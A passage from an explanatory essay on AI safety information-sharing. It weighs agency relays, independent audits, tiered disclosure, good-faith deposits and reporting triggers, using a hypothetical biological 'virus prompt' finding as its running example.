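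Bommasani and colleagues suggested in June 2025 that agencies could be authorized to send anonymized findings to other developers. SB 53 does not expressly grant that authority, and its annual summary would come too late to help anyone block the virus prompt. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to identify a company from the tests it describes.

**Vetted outside experts** can review confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors with access to models, internal records and staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

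The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor today could confirm that a company had fixed the virus prompt but might miss another finding the company had hidden. Companies that pay for their own audits may also choose lenient auditors, so the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

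Six companies have already accepted independent audits in their September agreement with the White House. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation. Audits also don't deliver warnings to other companies, so they would have to supplement an exchange rather than replace it.

**Tiered disclosure** gives different recipients different parts of the same finding. Kolt and colleagues propose a version in which only government would receive commercially sensitive information about how developers build and deploy their models. Government, participating developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. Unlike California's and the EU's rules, the proposal expressly includes near misses.

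For the virus prompt, officials would learn which biological papers and laboratory protocols the developer had used in training. Other developers and vetted virologists would not see that list, but they would learn how the team had tested the model, how much its answers added to what people could find without AI, and which safeguards had worked. Officials would know the company's name, but the other developers might not.

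The line between the tiers is not always clear. Kolt and colleagues recognize that a new method for aligning a model may reveal both how its developer reduces risk and how it makes a better product. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would take part in such a system, and the proposal carefully protects developers' trade secrets. It has no tier for the public, so users would still need a separate notice.

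Only developers that contributed would receive other developers' information. To strengthen this rule, each could pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. In the earlier example, A saved $1.67 million by withholding, so a slightly larger deposit would remove the incentive to withhold if withholding were always discovered. If it were discovered only one time in five, the deposit would have to exceed $8.3 million. A small developer might not be able to afford that, so the exchange would have to scale deposits to company size.

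Kolt and colleagues also leave open when developers should report. Developers could report a fixed number of days before each release, or whenever a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. A schedule tied to releases would not cover the virus prompt, because the five models are already in use. A capability threshold could cover it, but someone would have to define the threshold first.
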